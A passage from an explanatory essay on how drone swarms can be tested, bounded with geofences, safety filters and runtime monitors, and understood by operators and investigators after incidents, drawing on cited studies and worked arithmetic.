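Scaleout reports that the drone estimated a target's position to within one or two metres. It does not say how many runs it made or how often the drone misidentified an object, and a drone can locate a tractor to the nearest metre but still misidentify it as a missile launcher. According to InternetUA, the defence company BAE Systems Bofors did not mention the strike in its press release about the event. The published evidence therefore depends heavily on the company that made the software.

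The test used a single drone with no neighbours, so it cannot tell us anything about emergent behaviour. Scaleout calls coordination between several drones the logical next step.

### Why combat records are weak evidence

Combat should provide far more missions than anyone could run on a test range, and against a real enemy. Fink and Westlake write that Swarmer's software supported more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine from April 2024, many of them under persistent jamming.

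But the total of 100,000 missions does not show how often the software failed. It would be the same whether the drones had attacked the wrong thing on none of those missions, on 100 or on 10,000. "Supported" is also vague, because it could cover missions in which the software only helped one drone to navigate, and those provide no evidence about coordination.

Some claims report a result without the numbers needed to interpret it. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says that multi-drone control doubled one battalion's cargo deliveries within a month. It does not say how many deliveries the battalion made before, how many drones it lost, or whether it also received more drones. An increase from 10 deliveries to 20 would be much weaker evidence than one from 500 to 1,000.

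Reports from a war are also selective, because each side has reason to publicize its own successes and the other side's crimes and blunders. Commanders also choose their missions. An officer who knows that his drones lose one another in woods will send them over open fields, so his good record will not be evidence of how they perform in woods.

When drones are lost, their logs are often lost too, so the surviving records make a swarm look more reliable than it is. Suppose a unit flies 200 missions with three drones each and loses 90 of the 600 drones. Jamming brings down 60, gunfire brings down 20, and the other 10 crash into one another in pairs. The unit recovers 510 drones, and none of their logs contains a fatal collision. Drones collided on one mission in 40, but the officers may blame the enemy for all the losses. Radio data could reveal the collisions, unless jamming had already cut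 the link. Drones that explode on their targets leave even less to examine.

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone that was apparently heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (Tu.no, 2026), a Norwegian report based on the New York Times, says Ukrainian investigators believe that AI chose the drone's final target. According to *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026), they recovered a computer module containing unencrypted, readable object-recognition software. The investigators belonged to one side in the war, but they had physical evidence, which most combat claims lack. Encryption or a bigger explosion could have left them with much less. Even a complete reconstruction of what this single drone did would not explain how a group behaves.

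Finally, the system keeps changing. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* describes a war in which new technology arrives faster than most armies could test it. If a unit flies 100 missions without a failure and then installs new software, it has ruled out failure rates above about 3% only for the old version. It can combine those missions with later ones only if the update changed nothing that affects the failure rate, which is hard to know for a swarm. Scaleout's system can send a new recognition model to a whole group of drones without manual installation. Such an update leaves the coordination rules unchanged but alters what each drone identifies as a target, and therefore where its neighbours go.

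Combat evidence is much better at revealing a fault than at showing that faults are rare. One well-documented attack on the wrong target proves that the swarm can make that mistake, whatever happened on other missions. To estimate how often it does so, an armed force would have to record every mission, including the software version, the number of drones launched and recovered, the intended target, what the drones hit and every human takeover. It would also have to count unexplained losses as possible swarm failures until somebody found another cause.

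## Keeping the swarm inside enforced bounds during a mission

Even if neither tests nor combat records can show that a swarm's faults are rare, engineers can limit what a fault can cause. They choose the few most important bounds, such as "no drone leaves this area", and give each drone software that enforces them regardless of what the rest of its program does. They have to check this software before they can trust the bounds, but it is much simpler than the swarm.

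The Perdix planners accepted such a bound in place of a flight plan for each drone. According to *The Looming Swarm* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2019), Will Roper, who led the Pentagon office that developed Perdix, told the test range, "I can draw a box and make sure they don't leave that box."

If a swarm must stay inside a box, the range can keep other aircraft away without a flight plan showing where each drone will be at a given time. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli count limits on time and space as a way of controlling a swarm, and armed forces already use such limits. Fighter crews, for example, search an assigned box for targets whose positions nobody knows yet. Roper did not think the box solved every problem, and went on to ask how anyone would certify or test a swarm.

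### How wide the buffer must be

A geofence is a boundary stored in software, together with a response when a drone gets too close. Suppose one of the twenty search drones is flying straight at the hospital zone at 15 m/s. Engineers have put a buffer around the zone, and the drone starts to brake two seconds after it enters the buffer. In those two seconds it travels 15 × 2 = 30 metres. Braking at 5 m/s² then takes

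speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate) = 15² ÷ 10 = 22.5 metres,

so the drone stops 52.5 metres inside the buffer. The buffer must be wider than that, because the drone's estimate of its own position may be several metres out. Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference.

| Conditions | Distance before the drone stops |
|---|---|
| 15 m/s, two-second delay | 52.5 m |
| Tailwind raises the speed over the ground to 20 m/s | 80 m |
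| 15 m/s, delay cut to 0.2 seconds | 25.5 m |
| Speed limited to 5 m/s, two-second delay | 12.5 m |

A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air, so it has to turn away. If it can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², its turn has a radius of 45 metres, and it needs 75 metres in all.

The delay depends mainly on where the check takes place. A drone that compares its own position with a stored boundary can react in a fraction of a second, even when an enemy is jamming its radio. An operator who watches a map and sends an order adds her reaction time and the radio link's delay. Keeping the geofence separate from the swarming program also helps. When Verdoucq and colleagues flew their ten flocking drones outdoors, a separate flight-control system enforced the geofence, so a mistake in the flocking rules would not have switched it off.

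By the same arithmetic, two drones flying head-on with a two-second delay would have to react when they were 105 metres apart, which is too far for a swarm meant to fly close together. Designers therefore use rules based on the neighbours' current positions. In Horaira's simulations, each drone stays on its own side of an imaginary line halfway between it and each neighbour, with a small margin. Drones collided in all 720 runs without this rule and in none with it, although the rule made forming the picture take 14–23% longer. His proof that the rule works assumes that drones sense one another's positions exactly.

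### Safety filters

A safety filter checks every command before the drone carries it out, and changes the command as little as possible to make it safe. Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity *h* that is positive while the drone is safe and zero at the limit. For the geofence, *h* can be the number of metres left before the boundary. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, state the basic condition as

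rate of change of *h* + *α* × *h* ≥ 0,

where *α* is a positive number that the engineers choose. The condition lets *h* shrink, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. With *α* at 0.2 per second, a drone 100 metres from the boundary may approach it at up to 20 m/s, at 50 metres it may do 10 m/s, and at 5 metres only 1 m/s. A drone that starts on the safe side and always meets the condition never crosses. It can still fly freely along the boundary or away from it.

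The guarantee fails if the drone cannot physically carry out the filter's commands. With *α* at 0.2, a drone approaching at 15 m/s never has to brake harder than 3 m/s², which it can do. With *α* at 1, the filter would not act until the drone was 15 metres away, but the drone needs 22.5 metres to stop. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, find that heavier penalties in the filter cannot remove the shortfall caused by limited braking, so they add a wider margin to cover it.

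Margins also absorb small errors. *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026) reports three flights by one real drone in a hall. In one flight, *h* briefly fell below zero, but the drone touched nothing because its designers had set the limit further from obstacles than necessary. The drone had a radius of 22 centimetres, and its centre came within 25 centimetres of an obstacle.

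In a swarm, every pair of drones adds a condition, and twenty drones make 190 pairs. A filter that handles all the conditions together needs the position and intended command of every drone. Gadipudi and colleagues measured the calculation at 0.3 milliseconds for three robots and 16.9 milliseconds for twenty. The time for twenty is a third of the interval between commands, and it doesn't include collecting the data by radio.

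The researchers used the filter only in training. Their flights with three and five real drones ran without it, so those flights are not evidence that filters work. Their simulations do show a risk of relying on a filter. A controller trained by a standard learning method with the filter running collided in 98% of episodes once they removed the filter. The filter had been correcting unsafe moves, so the controller had not learned to avoid them.

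### Robots that block one another

Filters work less well when robots are crowded together. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation*, simulated robots crossing an open area to reach their goals, with 50 trials for each team size. They compared an ordinary barrier filter with one that also checks whether, after the next move, the robots could still brake to a standstill without coming too close to one another. If they couldn't, the software mixes in as much braking as needed.

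| Robots | Ordinary filter: trials with a violation | Ordinary filter: robots that arrived | With braking check: trials with a violation | With braking check: robots that arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 98.0% | 0% | 98.0% |
| 20 | 52% | 94.2% | 0% | 92.0% |
| 30 | 86% | 90.2% | 0% | 85.6% |

A violation here means that two robots came closer than the required distance, not necessarily that they touched. The ordinary filter fails because a robot with several neighbours can face conditions that it can meet individually but not all at once. Letting each robot choose how much to brake did not solve this. In 26 of the 50 trials with thirty robots, two choices that had each passed the check failed when combined, so robots close to one another had to share a single braking setting.

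Fifty trials without a violation rule out a violation rate above about 6%, but that limit is far above 1 in 1,000. Kim and colleagues also tested five physical robots, which crossed safely with the braking check and collided without it.

In the largest team with the braking check, about one robot in seven failed to arrive. The robots had only 50 seconds, so some may have been slow rather than stuck. Robots did get stuck in other studies. In *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a single simulated drone made 300 flights among obstacles without a collision, and the flights that failed all ended in deadlock, with the drone stuck at the edge of an obstacle's safety margin. *FORMULA* (2026) describes four simulated robots that stalled in front of a crossing because the rule to keep apart conflicted with the rule to hold formation.

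A deadlock violates the liveness property even though it satisfies the safety property. It can also become dangerous, since a hovering drone eventually runs out of battery. One remedy is to decide in advance which drone gives way. Rostomyan and colleagues build such preferences into the controller and derive conditions under which deadlock cannot occur, though they have tested the method only in simulation.

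### Runtime monitors

A filter may adjust any command. A runtime monitor leaves the swarm alone until it predicts that a bound will fail. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, tested one outdoors on eight drones. It works as follows:

1. Every half second, each drone calculates a box of space containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds.
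2. It broadcasts the box to the others.
3. It compares the boxes it receives with its own.
4. If two boxes overlap, the drone brakes and hovers until the ground station sends an all-clear.

The researchers then ordered all the drones to the same point at the same height, as a faulty controller might. The monitor detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds ahead, and the drones avoided every one. This is good evidence that a monitor can catch a mistake that affects the whole swarm at once. It is weaker evidence of how often the monitor would miss a collision, because 140 successes, even if independent, rule out only miss rates above about 2%. Such evidence is also scarce. Phillips and colleagues reviewed 330 recent papers on multi-robot systems and found that 8% included an outdoor experiment and 1% included one with more than three drones.

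The radio was the weak point, delivering on average only about 60% of the expected messages. In the second round of tests, the slowest messages took between 1.9 and 2.8 seconds. A four-second forecast that arrives 2.8 seconds late leaves 1.2 seconds to act, but a search drone flying at 15 m/s needs three seconds to brake. Repeating messages helps. If each copy has a 40% chance of getting lost, the chance that at least one of five gets through is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. This assumes the losses are independent, but a hill or a jammer could block all five.

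### Rules about the whole group

Collisions are fairly easy to monitor because each involves two drones that are close together. Suppose instead no more than three drones may be within 500 metres of the hospital, so that a rescue helicopter can get in. No drone can check this from its own position alone. It has to hear from the other nineteen, and if each message has a 60% chance of arriving, the chance of hearing from all of them in one round is about 1 in 16,000. The chance of hearing from each at least once in five rounds is 82%, but some of the positions are then two seconds old, and a drone can fly 30 metres in that time.

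A swarm can also split into two groups that are out of radio range of each other. Each group might then treat the other as lost and send drones to replace it, and the total near the hospital could reach six without any drone breaking its instructions.

In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric*, Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) simulated a swarm that broke a mission rule while every vehicle stayed within its own limits. They argue that a monitor with missing reports should return "unknown" instead of an all-clear. Somebody must still decide what the drones do when the result is "unknown", since stopping would let an enemy halt the swarm by jamming it, and carrying on would leave the rule unenforced.

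Engineers can avoid the problem by turning the group rule into individual ones. They might let drones 1, 2 and 3 enter the area around the hospital and bar the rest. Each drone can then follow its rule without receiving any messages, but if the enemy shoots down all three, no other drone is allowed to take their place.

### Losing contact and aborting

Drones need a response programmed in advance for when they lose contact, and each of the usual choices can go wrong in a swarm:

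- **Hover.** The drones wait for the link to return, using up their batteries and blocking others.
- **Return to base.** Twenty drones may head for the same point at once. They need different heights or arrival times, and routes that avoid the hospital.
- **Land.** The nearest ground may be a road, or enemy territory.
- **Continue.** The drones carry on with orders that may be out of date, which is a much more serious risk if they are armed.

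Drones also need a rule for deciding that contact is lost. In Horaira's swarm, a drone's claim to a position fades unless the drone keeps renewing it, so a crashed drone drops out without an announcement. The waiting time is a compromise between false alarms and delay. With two messages a second and a 40% loss rate, three messages in a row go missing by chance about 6% of the time. Waiting for ten missed messages makes a false alarm very unlikely but takes five seconds, during which the drone may fly 75 metres.

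An abort order has to reach every drone. If each broadcast has a 60% chance of reaching any given drone, the operator must send it ten times to cut the chance that at least one of the twenty misses the order to about 1 in 500. Phillips and colleagues gave each drone a second, long-range radio used only for contact with the ground. *A Zero-Trust Approach to Autonomic Swarm Security, Resilience, and Safety*, a paper from TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, suggests switching to light signals when radio fails and describes a proposal for machines that shut themselves down.

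Drones that stop unless they keep receiving permission to continue are safer than drones that fly until told to stop. A lost message then causes an unnecessary halt instead of an unwanted flight. However, jamming can easily defeat such a swarm, so a commander facing a capable enemy will be tempted to switch the requirement off.

### False positions and shared faults

A geofence is only as reliable as the drone's estimate of its position. If an enemy's false satellite signals shift that estimate by 80 metres, a 60-metre buffer will not be enough to keep the drone out of the hospital zone, and its log will record only positions outside the zone.

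TII proposes that drones compare their data and discount any drone whose readings look wrong. This could catch a single drone with a false position, like those Yao and colleagues simulated. It would not help if the same false signal shifted all twenty drones' position readings by the same amount, because the readings would still agree. The drones would need an independent source of position data, such as a camera that recognizes landmarks. Checking also takes time. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, warns that even a delay of seconds in confirming data may hinder a fast-moving operation. Every extra second also adds 15 metres to the buffer.

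Drones with identical software also share its faults. Phillips and colleagues allowed 5 milliseconds for calculating each box, but in the first round of tests all eight drones took longer, up to 15 or 16 milliseconds. The overrun was harmless and the team corrected it, but a wrong coordinate in the hospital's boundary would also reach every drone.

Suppose that a swarm has twenty drones and each drone's geofence fails on one mission in 1,000. If the failures are independent, at least one drone crosses the boundary on about 2% of missions, nearly always alone. If one shared fault causes them all, drones cross on only 0.1% of missions, but all twenty cross together. The second swarm would score about twenty times better on a requirement that counts missions with at least one violation. Engineers therefore also need a limit on how many drones may fail at once, and a reason to believe that the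 backup does not share the fault.

### Doing the wrong thing inside the box

Drones can obey every bound and still be useless or harmful. The twenty drones that gathered over a farmyard would have satisfied a geofence and a separation rule throughout. A monitor that checks progress could catch that particular failure, for instance by recalling the drones if they have searched no new ground for ten minutes.

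A rule against attacking the wrong target is much harder to enforce. A drone can measure its distance from a boundary, but it has no comparable way to measure whether the vehicle below is a military truck or a tractor. A monitor that used the same camera and recognition software would repeat the drone's mistake. A more accurate monitor would help, but engineers would then have to show how often it was wrong, which the box was supposed to make unnecessary.

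## Whether people can understand the swarm, during and after a mission

A geofence cannot stop a drone from attacking the wrong vehicle inside the permitted area. Preventing such a mistake may require a person to foresee it and intervene, which she can do only if she understands what the swarm is doing.

Understanding involves three separate abilities. An operator whose twenty drones are searching a valley might predict that they will gather over a farmyard, recognise that they are gathering there, or explain afterwards why they did. People can have one ability without the others. Anyone can recognise a flock of starlings, for example, but few could predict where it will be in half a minute. Prediction and recognition help an operator to intervene during a mission, while explanation helps engineers to prevent a repeat. UNIDIR reported that the developers were concerned about explanation as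 well as prediction.

### Recognising what the swarm is doing

People are good at seeing group motion. Walker (2017), in *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, showed 72 people 20-second videos of 2,048 simulated robots. Some robots gathered at a point, flocked or spread out, while the rest moved at random. The share of random robots rose after each correct answer and fell after each wrong one. On average, people could still name the behaviour when about 85% of the robots moved at random. Many said they unfocused their eyes and watched the whole screen instead of following single robots.

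If people can recognise a flock when only 15% of the robots are flocking, seeing one gives them little information about how many robots are working properly. Participants also did worst on videos where every robot moved at random, so they may have seen patterns that were not there.

Noticing a partial failure is harder. In *Detecting Swarm Degradation*, Capiola, Johnson and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could tell when robots broke away from a simulated flock and how many had left. They concluded that people "are not competent" at either, in line with an earlier experiment. However, the clusters that a computer analysis found in the simulations correlated with the swarm's reliability. Software might therefore warn operators of faults they cannot see, though the researchers left real-time use to future work.

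People are better at recognising a fault in a swarm when it has visible effects. In *Trust Repairing for Human-Swarm Cooperation in Dynamic Task Response* (2020), participants judged whether faulty robots had affected the swarm. They were right 55% of the time in one scenario, and 96% and 89% of the time in two others, where the swarm had to respond to changes. A fault may therefore go unnoticed until its effects appear during the task, which could be too late if the task is an attack.

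Even 96% accuracy may not be enough when faults are rare. Suppose that 10 missions in 1,000 are faulty, and that an operator correctly judges 96% of the faulty missions and 96% of the good ones. She would stop nearly all of the 10 faulty missions, but also about 40 of the 990 good ones. A commander who saw her stop about four good missions for every faulty one might tell her not to intervene.

An operator's experience may not carry over to a new type of drone either. *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics* (2026) describes three robot swarms that performed for audiences using the same collective rules. One of these rules produced a slowly drifting lattice in one swarm, a constantly moving cloud in another and an almost stationary formation in the third. Someone who had learned what normal behaviour looked like in one swarm could mistake another swarm's normal behaviour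 for a fault.

### Predicting where it will go

Prediction was much harder than recognition in Walker's experiments. He asked 26 people to watch 256 simulated robots for 30 seconds and draw on a touch screen the area the swarm would cover at the end. They could update their drawings as they watched. He scored each drawing by dividing the area it shared with the true result by the total area the two covered together, so a perfect drawing scored 100%.

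| Behaviour | Average score, all predictions | Average score, first 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading out | 66% | 63% |
| Gathering at a point | 43% | 34% |
| Flocking | 40% | 25% |

For example, if the swarm covers a square 500 metres wide and an operator draws a square of the right size but directly to one side of the correct position, a score of 40% means her square is about 215 metres off, and a score of 25% means it is 300 metres off. An operator who made errors of that size could not tell whether a flock would enter the hospital zone or pass beside it. The participants had little practice, so trained operators might do better.

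Gathering was the easiest behaviour to recognise but far from the easiest to predict. An operator may therefore recognise what the swarm is doing without knowing where it will end up.

Participants predicted about as well from a simple summary as from a display of every robot. The summary showed an outline of the swarm, a second outline around its middle half and a mark at its centre. It takes 34 numbers per update, while the position and heading of 256 robots take 768, so it would suit a jammed radio link. Most people still preferred to see every robot. In another of Walker's experiments, people steering a swarm to a goal did not do worst with the display they liked least. A buyer who relies on operators' preferences could therefore easily choose the wrong display.

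An operator also has to predict whether a problem will solve itself. Walker and others use the term "neglect benevolence" to describe how a swarm may need time to settle between commands. If the search drones bunch together for a few seconds, a hasty correction could disrupt a manoeuvre that was about to spread them out, but if the bunching is a real fault, waiting makes it worse.

### Trust that does not follow reliability

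*Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions* (Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people rely less on a swarm when more of its robots fail. Twenty-three people worked with 256 simulated robots that searched for targets. One minute into each three-minute trial, between 5% and 50% of the robots failed. Participants could then change the swarm's direction once, at any time. They earned ten cents for every target found, which gave them a reason to judge well.

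The researchers treated waiting as a sign of reliance. If reliance had followed reliability, people would have stepped in sooner as more robots failed.

| Robots that failed | Average wait before stepping in |
|---|---|
| 5% | 33 seconds |
| 10% | 19 seconds |
| 15% | 25 seconds |
| 20% | 26 seconds |
| 25% | 29 seconds |
| 50% | 14 seconds |

The waits show no steady trend, and the share of failed robots explained only about 3% of their variation. People who called the swarm trustworthy also tended to say they would rely on it (correlation 0.35), but neither answer was clearly related to how long they waited (correlations of −0.01 for trustworthiness and −0.10 for the intention to rely).

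This is weak evidence that failures have no effect on reliance. The experiment was too small to reliably detect an effect of 3%, and people did step in soonest when half the robots failed. How long people wait before stepping in is also an imperfect measure, because a person may redirect a swarm she trusts to find more targets. The gap between what people said and did matters more for an armed force, because a questionnaire in which operators say they trust the swarm does not show when they would abort a mission.

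In a later online experiment, Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, found that people said they were less willing to rely on a swarm with more failed robots, even after the researchers had allowed for the number of targets it found. These people were not necessarily wrong, since a swarm that has lost half its robots has fewer in reserve for the next mission. But Nam, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms*, found that people more generally tended to judge swarms by their physical characteristics, because they could not clearly see how well the swarms were doing their task.

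Walker's experiment on trust shows how this could mislead an operator. Twenty-two people steered 32 simulated robots around obstacles to find hidden targets. In two of the three trials, he weakened the robots' tendency to match their neighbours' direction at five moments. The participants' trust ratings hardly differed between trials with and without these faults. Their steady trust may have been justified, because the faults did not clearly reduce the number of targets found. Trust fell when the robots' headings varied more, and this accounted for about 19% of the variation in the ratings. A healthy swarm halfway through a turn may also have scattered headings, so an operator could lose trust in it when nothing is wrong.

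Walker also showed half the participants lines indicating which robots could communicate and a graph of the swarm's size. These participants did not find significantly more targets than the others, but they reported a higher workload and less trust. Some said the graph drew their eyes away from the swarm, and Walker recommends placing such information on top of the swarm instead.

An armed force could measure calibration directly by giving operators a mix of sound and faulty missions in a simulator. It would count how many faulty missions they let continue and how many sound ones they stop. The mix needs many sound missions, because operators who expect a fault every time will look for one.

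### One commander and a hundred vehicles

One person can direct a very large group of robots. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the workload of a commander during OFFSET's final field exercise. The commander, who was on the team that competed with Northrop Grumman's, wore sensors, and an algorithm used five components of workload to estimate the total. The estimate often crossed the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions.

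According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, the longest overload in one part of a mission lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, and 95% of the estimates were in the normal range. A drone flying at 15 m/s covers 3.2 kilometres in that time, so even a short overload could hide a serious mistake.

The study shows that a trained commander can run a hundred vehicles, but it provides weaker evidence that she understands them. Adams compares her to an American football quarterback, who selects a play and makes small adjustments. Because the plays were written in advance, she knew roughly what to expect, unlike a commander whose drones coordinate only by reacting to their neighbours. Completing the mission also doesn't show that she would have noticed a vehicle heading for the wrong building. Adams helped lead the team that built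 the system, so an independent test would be useful.

The operator's workload is likely to rise when something goes wrong, which is also when they most need to understand the swarm. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), 18 volunteers worked with robots through several kinds of interface. Their heart rate and skin response rose when something the robots needed was missing and the volunteers had to send the robots to look for an alternative. Tasks the robots could carry out at once had little effect.

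An operator who loses drones a few at a time may not find the job easier straight away. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 34 people watched seven-second clips of up to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload. When a clip contained two fewer drones than the one before, they generally rated their workload at least as high as when the number had stayed at the lower level. Their accuracy hardly changed. The effect on workload disappeared after larger drops. The researchers point out that software can do most of this kind of monitoring.

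### What experts want a swarm to explain

Designers can have the swarm's software explain its movements to the operator, who would otherwise have to interpret them on a screen. For *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023) asked 26 swarm experts what such explanations should cover. About three-quarters of the experts were researchers, lecturers or doctoral students, and most of the rest worked in industry. The study, run at the University of Southampton, used an online questionnaire about drones searching for survivors after a hurricane.

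The experts considered two failures. In one, the swarm suddenly stopped on its way to the search area, and in the other, it missed some casualties. They suggested explanations for each failure and wrote down the questions they would ask to find its cause.

| Subject | Mentions in explanations | Mentions in questions | What an expert might ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between robots | 24 | 18 | How many of the robots detected the casualty? |
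| Route | 22 | 14 | Why did the swarm take this route and not another? |
| Communication | 19 | 6 | How accurately are the robots exchanging information? |
| Hardware | 16 | 5 | What can the sensors not detect? |
| Division of tasks | 14 | 8 | Why did this group get this task? |
| Design | 5 | 6 | How did the designers choose the size of the swarm? |

Agreement between robots came first in both columns, and a single robot has no equivalent. For an operator watching drones gather over a farmyard, the most useful message might be "one drone has identified a truck, and eleven are following it". She would then know to check that one drone's camera picture before the group acts on it.

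The numbers are only a rough guide to priorities. They count mentions rather than experts, and they depend on the two failures chosen. A scenario in which drones attacked the wrong vehicle would probably have produced more questions about sensors and orders. The experts build and study swarms, and a sergeant who has to operate one may want something simpler.

The experts saw three difficulties with explanations. Reading one takes time that an operator may not have in an emergency. More robots produce more information, most of it irrelevant to any one decision. And the explanation may be wrong, because the software that produces it may have old or incomplete reports from the robots. One expert suggested hiding explanations that no longer match the swarm's current state. Marking them as out of date would be safer in some cases, since an operator who sees no explanation may assume all is well.

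Summaries can reduce the amount of information. Naiseh and colleagues describe an experiment by Mualla and colleagues in which one group received no explanations, another received explanations from every robot, and a third received a filtered selection. People preferred the filtered version, and it led to more trust and a better understanding of the swarm.

More trust is an improvement only if the swarm is reliable. To find out whether explanations improve decisions, researchers would need to give operators both working and faulty swarms, and compare how often the operators correctly continue or abort the mission with and without explanations. Some of the explanations should be false, because an operator who believes a confident but wrong explanation of a faulty swarm may do worse than one who gets none.

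### Reconstructing an event step by step

After a failure, investigators have more time and can use information that never reached the operator. Suppose that six of the twenty search drones fly into the hospital zone and two of them crash there. A reconstruction might go as follows:

1. **Collect the logs.** Investigators copy the memory of every drone they can find, along with the ground station's records. They need each drone's positions, sensor readings, messages, controller states, settings and exact software version. If the drones' rules involve chance, they also need the random numbers that the drones used.
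2. **Align the clocks.** They put all the logs on a single timeline.
3. **Recover the commands.** They establish what the operator ordered, how the software translated it, and which drones received it and when. One drone may still have been following an earlier order.
4. **Replay the mission.** They feed the recorded inputs into the same software. If it produces the turns that the drones made, the record is probably complete. If it does not, something is missing.
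5. **Change one factor at a time.** They might remove one drone's mistaken identification of an ambulance as the missing vehicle, then run the mission again. If the drones now stay out of the zone, the mistake made a difference.

Professionals already expect to keep some of these records. For *Industry Led Use-Case Development for Human-Swarm Operations*, Clark, Naiseh and colleagues held a workshop with 11 people from defence and maritime organisations who operate, manage or design unmanned vehicles. The resulting plan for a search mission includes an audit trail so that an analyst can follow what the swarm is doing. If communication breaks down, the drones fall back on behaviours agreed in advance. An audit trail kept only on the ground would then have a gap, so the drones must also keep their own logs.

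Aligning the clocks matters because even small errors can mislead investigators. At 15 m/s, an error of half a second shifts a drone's recorded position by 7.5 metres, enough to make a collision look like a near miss. It can also reverse the apparent cause and effect. For example, the logs might show drone A turning towards the hospital at 10:02:03.2 and drone B at 10:02:03.4, so that B seems to have followed A. If B's clock was half a second fast, B really turned at 10:02:02.9, and A may have followed B.

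Drones can take accurate time from navigation satellites, so large errors are most likely when an enemy is jamming or faking those signals. Investigators can then use messages between the drones. If A sends a message at time *t*₁, B receives it at *t*₂ and replies at *t*₃, and A receives the reply at *t*₄, then B's clock is ahead of A's by

((*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₄)) ÷ 2.

A's clock supplies *t*₁ and *t*₄, and B's clock supplies *t*₂ and *t*₃. With times of 10.0, 10.6, 10.7 and 10.3 seconds, the formula gives half a second. It assumes that both messages took equally long. If one took 0.1 seconds and the other 1.9, the answer is wrong by 0.9 seconds, or 13.5 metres of flight. Investigators can reduce the error by using many pairs of messages and relying on the fastest.

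### Missing logs and misleading patterns

When a drone is destroyed, its logs are lost too, and those may be the logs that mattered most. If the two crashed drones burned, investigators may still have the messages that other drones received from them, but not the camera image in which one of them misidentified an ambulance as the missing vehicle.

The drones could send copies of their logs to one another. Suppose each log is stored on its own drone and three others, and an enemy destroys ten of the twenty drones at random. The chance of losing all four copies of a given log is then about 4%. But a missile or a jammer tends to affect drones that are close together, so the copies should go to distant drones or to the ground. Each copy also gives the enemy another chance to capture the log. Encryption can stop the enemy from reading it, but an outside investigator can't read it either unless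 the armed force hands over the key.

Without the logs, investigators may have only the drones' tracks, perhaps from radar or a bystander's video. Different mechanisms can produce the same motion, as Vega and Nowzari pointed out about the ring of robots, so tracks are poor evidence of the rules the drones followed.

The six drones near the hospital might have similar tracks in each of these cases:

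- One drone made a mistake and the others followed it. The designers should weaken the drones' attraction to their neighbours.
- All six made the same mistake independently. They need better recognition software.
- All six received the same false coordinate. Somebody must correct the map or find out who sent it.

An armed force that investigates its own swarm has the program, which makes this problem much smaller. The problem remains serious for anyone examining an enemy's swarm. It also remains serious when drones learn during a mission, because their program may have changed between takeoff and the crash.

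### Changing one factor at a time

Investigators can replay what happened from the recorded inputs alone, but they need a simulator to work out what would have happened otherwise, because drones that take a different path will see different things and receive different messages. The answer is therefore only as reliable as the simulator. If the real drones align at a different setting from the simulated ones, as Verdoucq's did near Bordeaux, the investigators may wrongly conclude that a rule was not at fault.

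Chance also makes it harder to say whether the mistaken identification caused the incursion. The drones might enter the zone in 600 of 1,000 simulated runs with the mistake and in 30 of 1,000 without it. The mistake would then make an incursion twenty times as likely, but investigators could not rule out that this one would have happened anyway.

Changing one factor at a time can also miss a cause when another cause is enough to produce the same result. If two drones both mistook the ambulance for the missing vehicle, correcting either mistake alone changes nothing, because the other drone still draws the group to the ambulance. The investigators would wrongly conclude that neither mistake mattered. They can catch this by changing factors in pairs, but thirty factors make 435 pairs, and each pair needs many runs. In a swarm of identical drones, shared mistakes are common enough to justify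 the extra work.

### Whether a replay is an explanation

Even a perfect replay may not explain why a swarm behaved as it did. A replay of the circling robots would show every robot obeying its turning rule at every moment, but not why the rule produces a ring or how wide the ring would be with two more robots.

An explanation should let people predict what would happen in cases they haven't seen. For the farmyard, it might be "when more than five drones are within 100 metres of a possible find, their attraction to one another outweighs the rule that spreads them out". This statement is about the group, and no single log contains it. Investigators can test it by predicting the results of ten new simulations before running them. If only half of their predictions are right, they have not yet explained the event, even though they have a record of it.

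Learned controllers make a swarm's behaviour harder to understand. A replay can reproduce every command a neural network gave, and investigators can find out which inputs mattered by changing them one by one. They may learn, for example, that the drone would have flown on if the tractor had been in shadow. But the network's behaviour in other situations may not follow any short rule, so investigators would have to check each one separately.

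How much explanation is enough depends on who needs it. An investigator needs the order of events, the factors that affected the outcome and a record that others can check, particularly if a court may have to decide who was responsible. She can take months and may need to explain only the one event.

A commander's more urgent question is whether to fly the swarm again tomorrow. He may not need to know why the drones gathered if engineers can tell him that it happens only near parked vehicles and tomorrow's search is over open water. But he risks accepting a convenient explanation because he needs the swarm.

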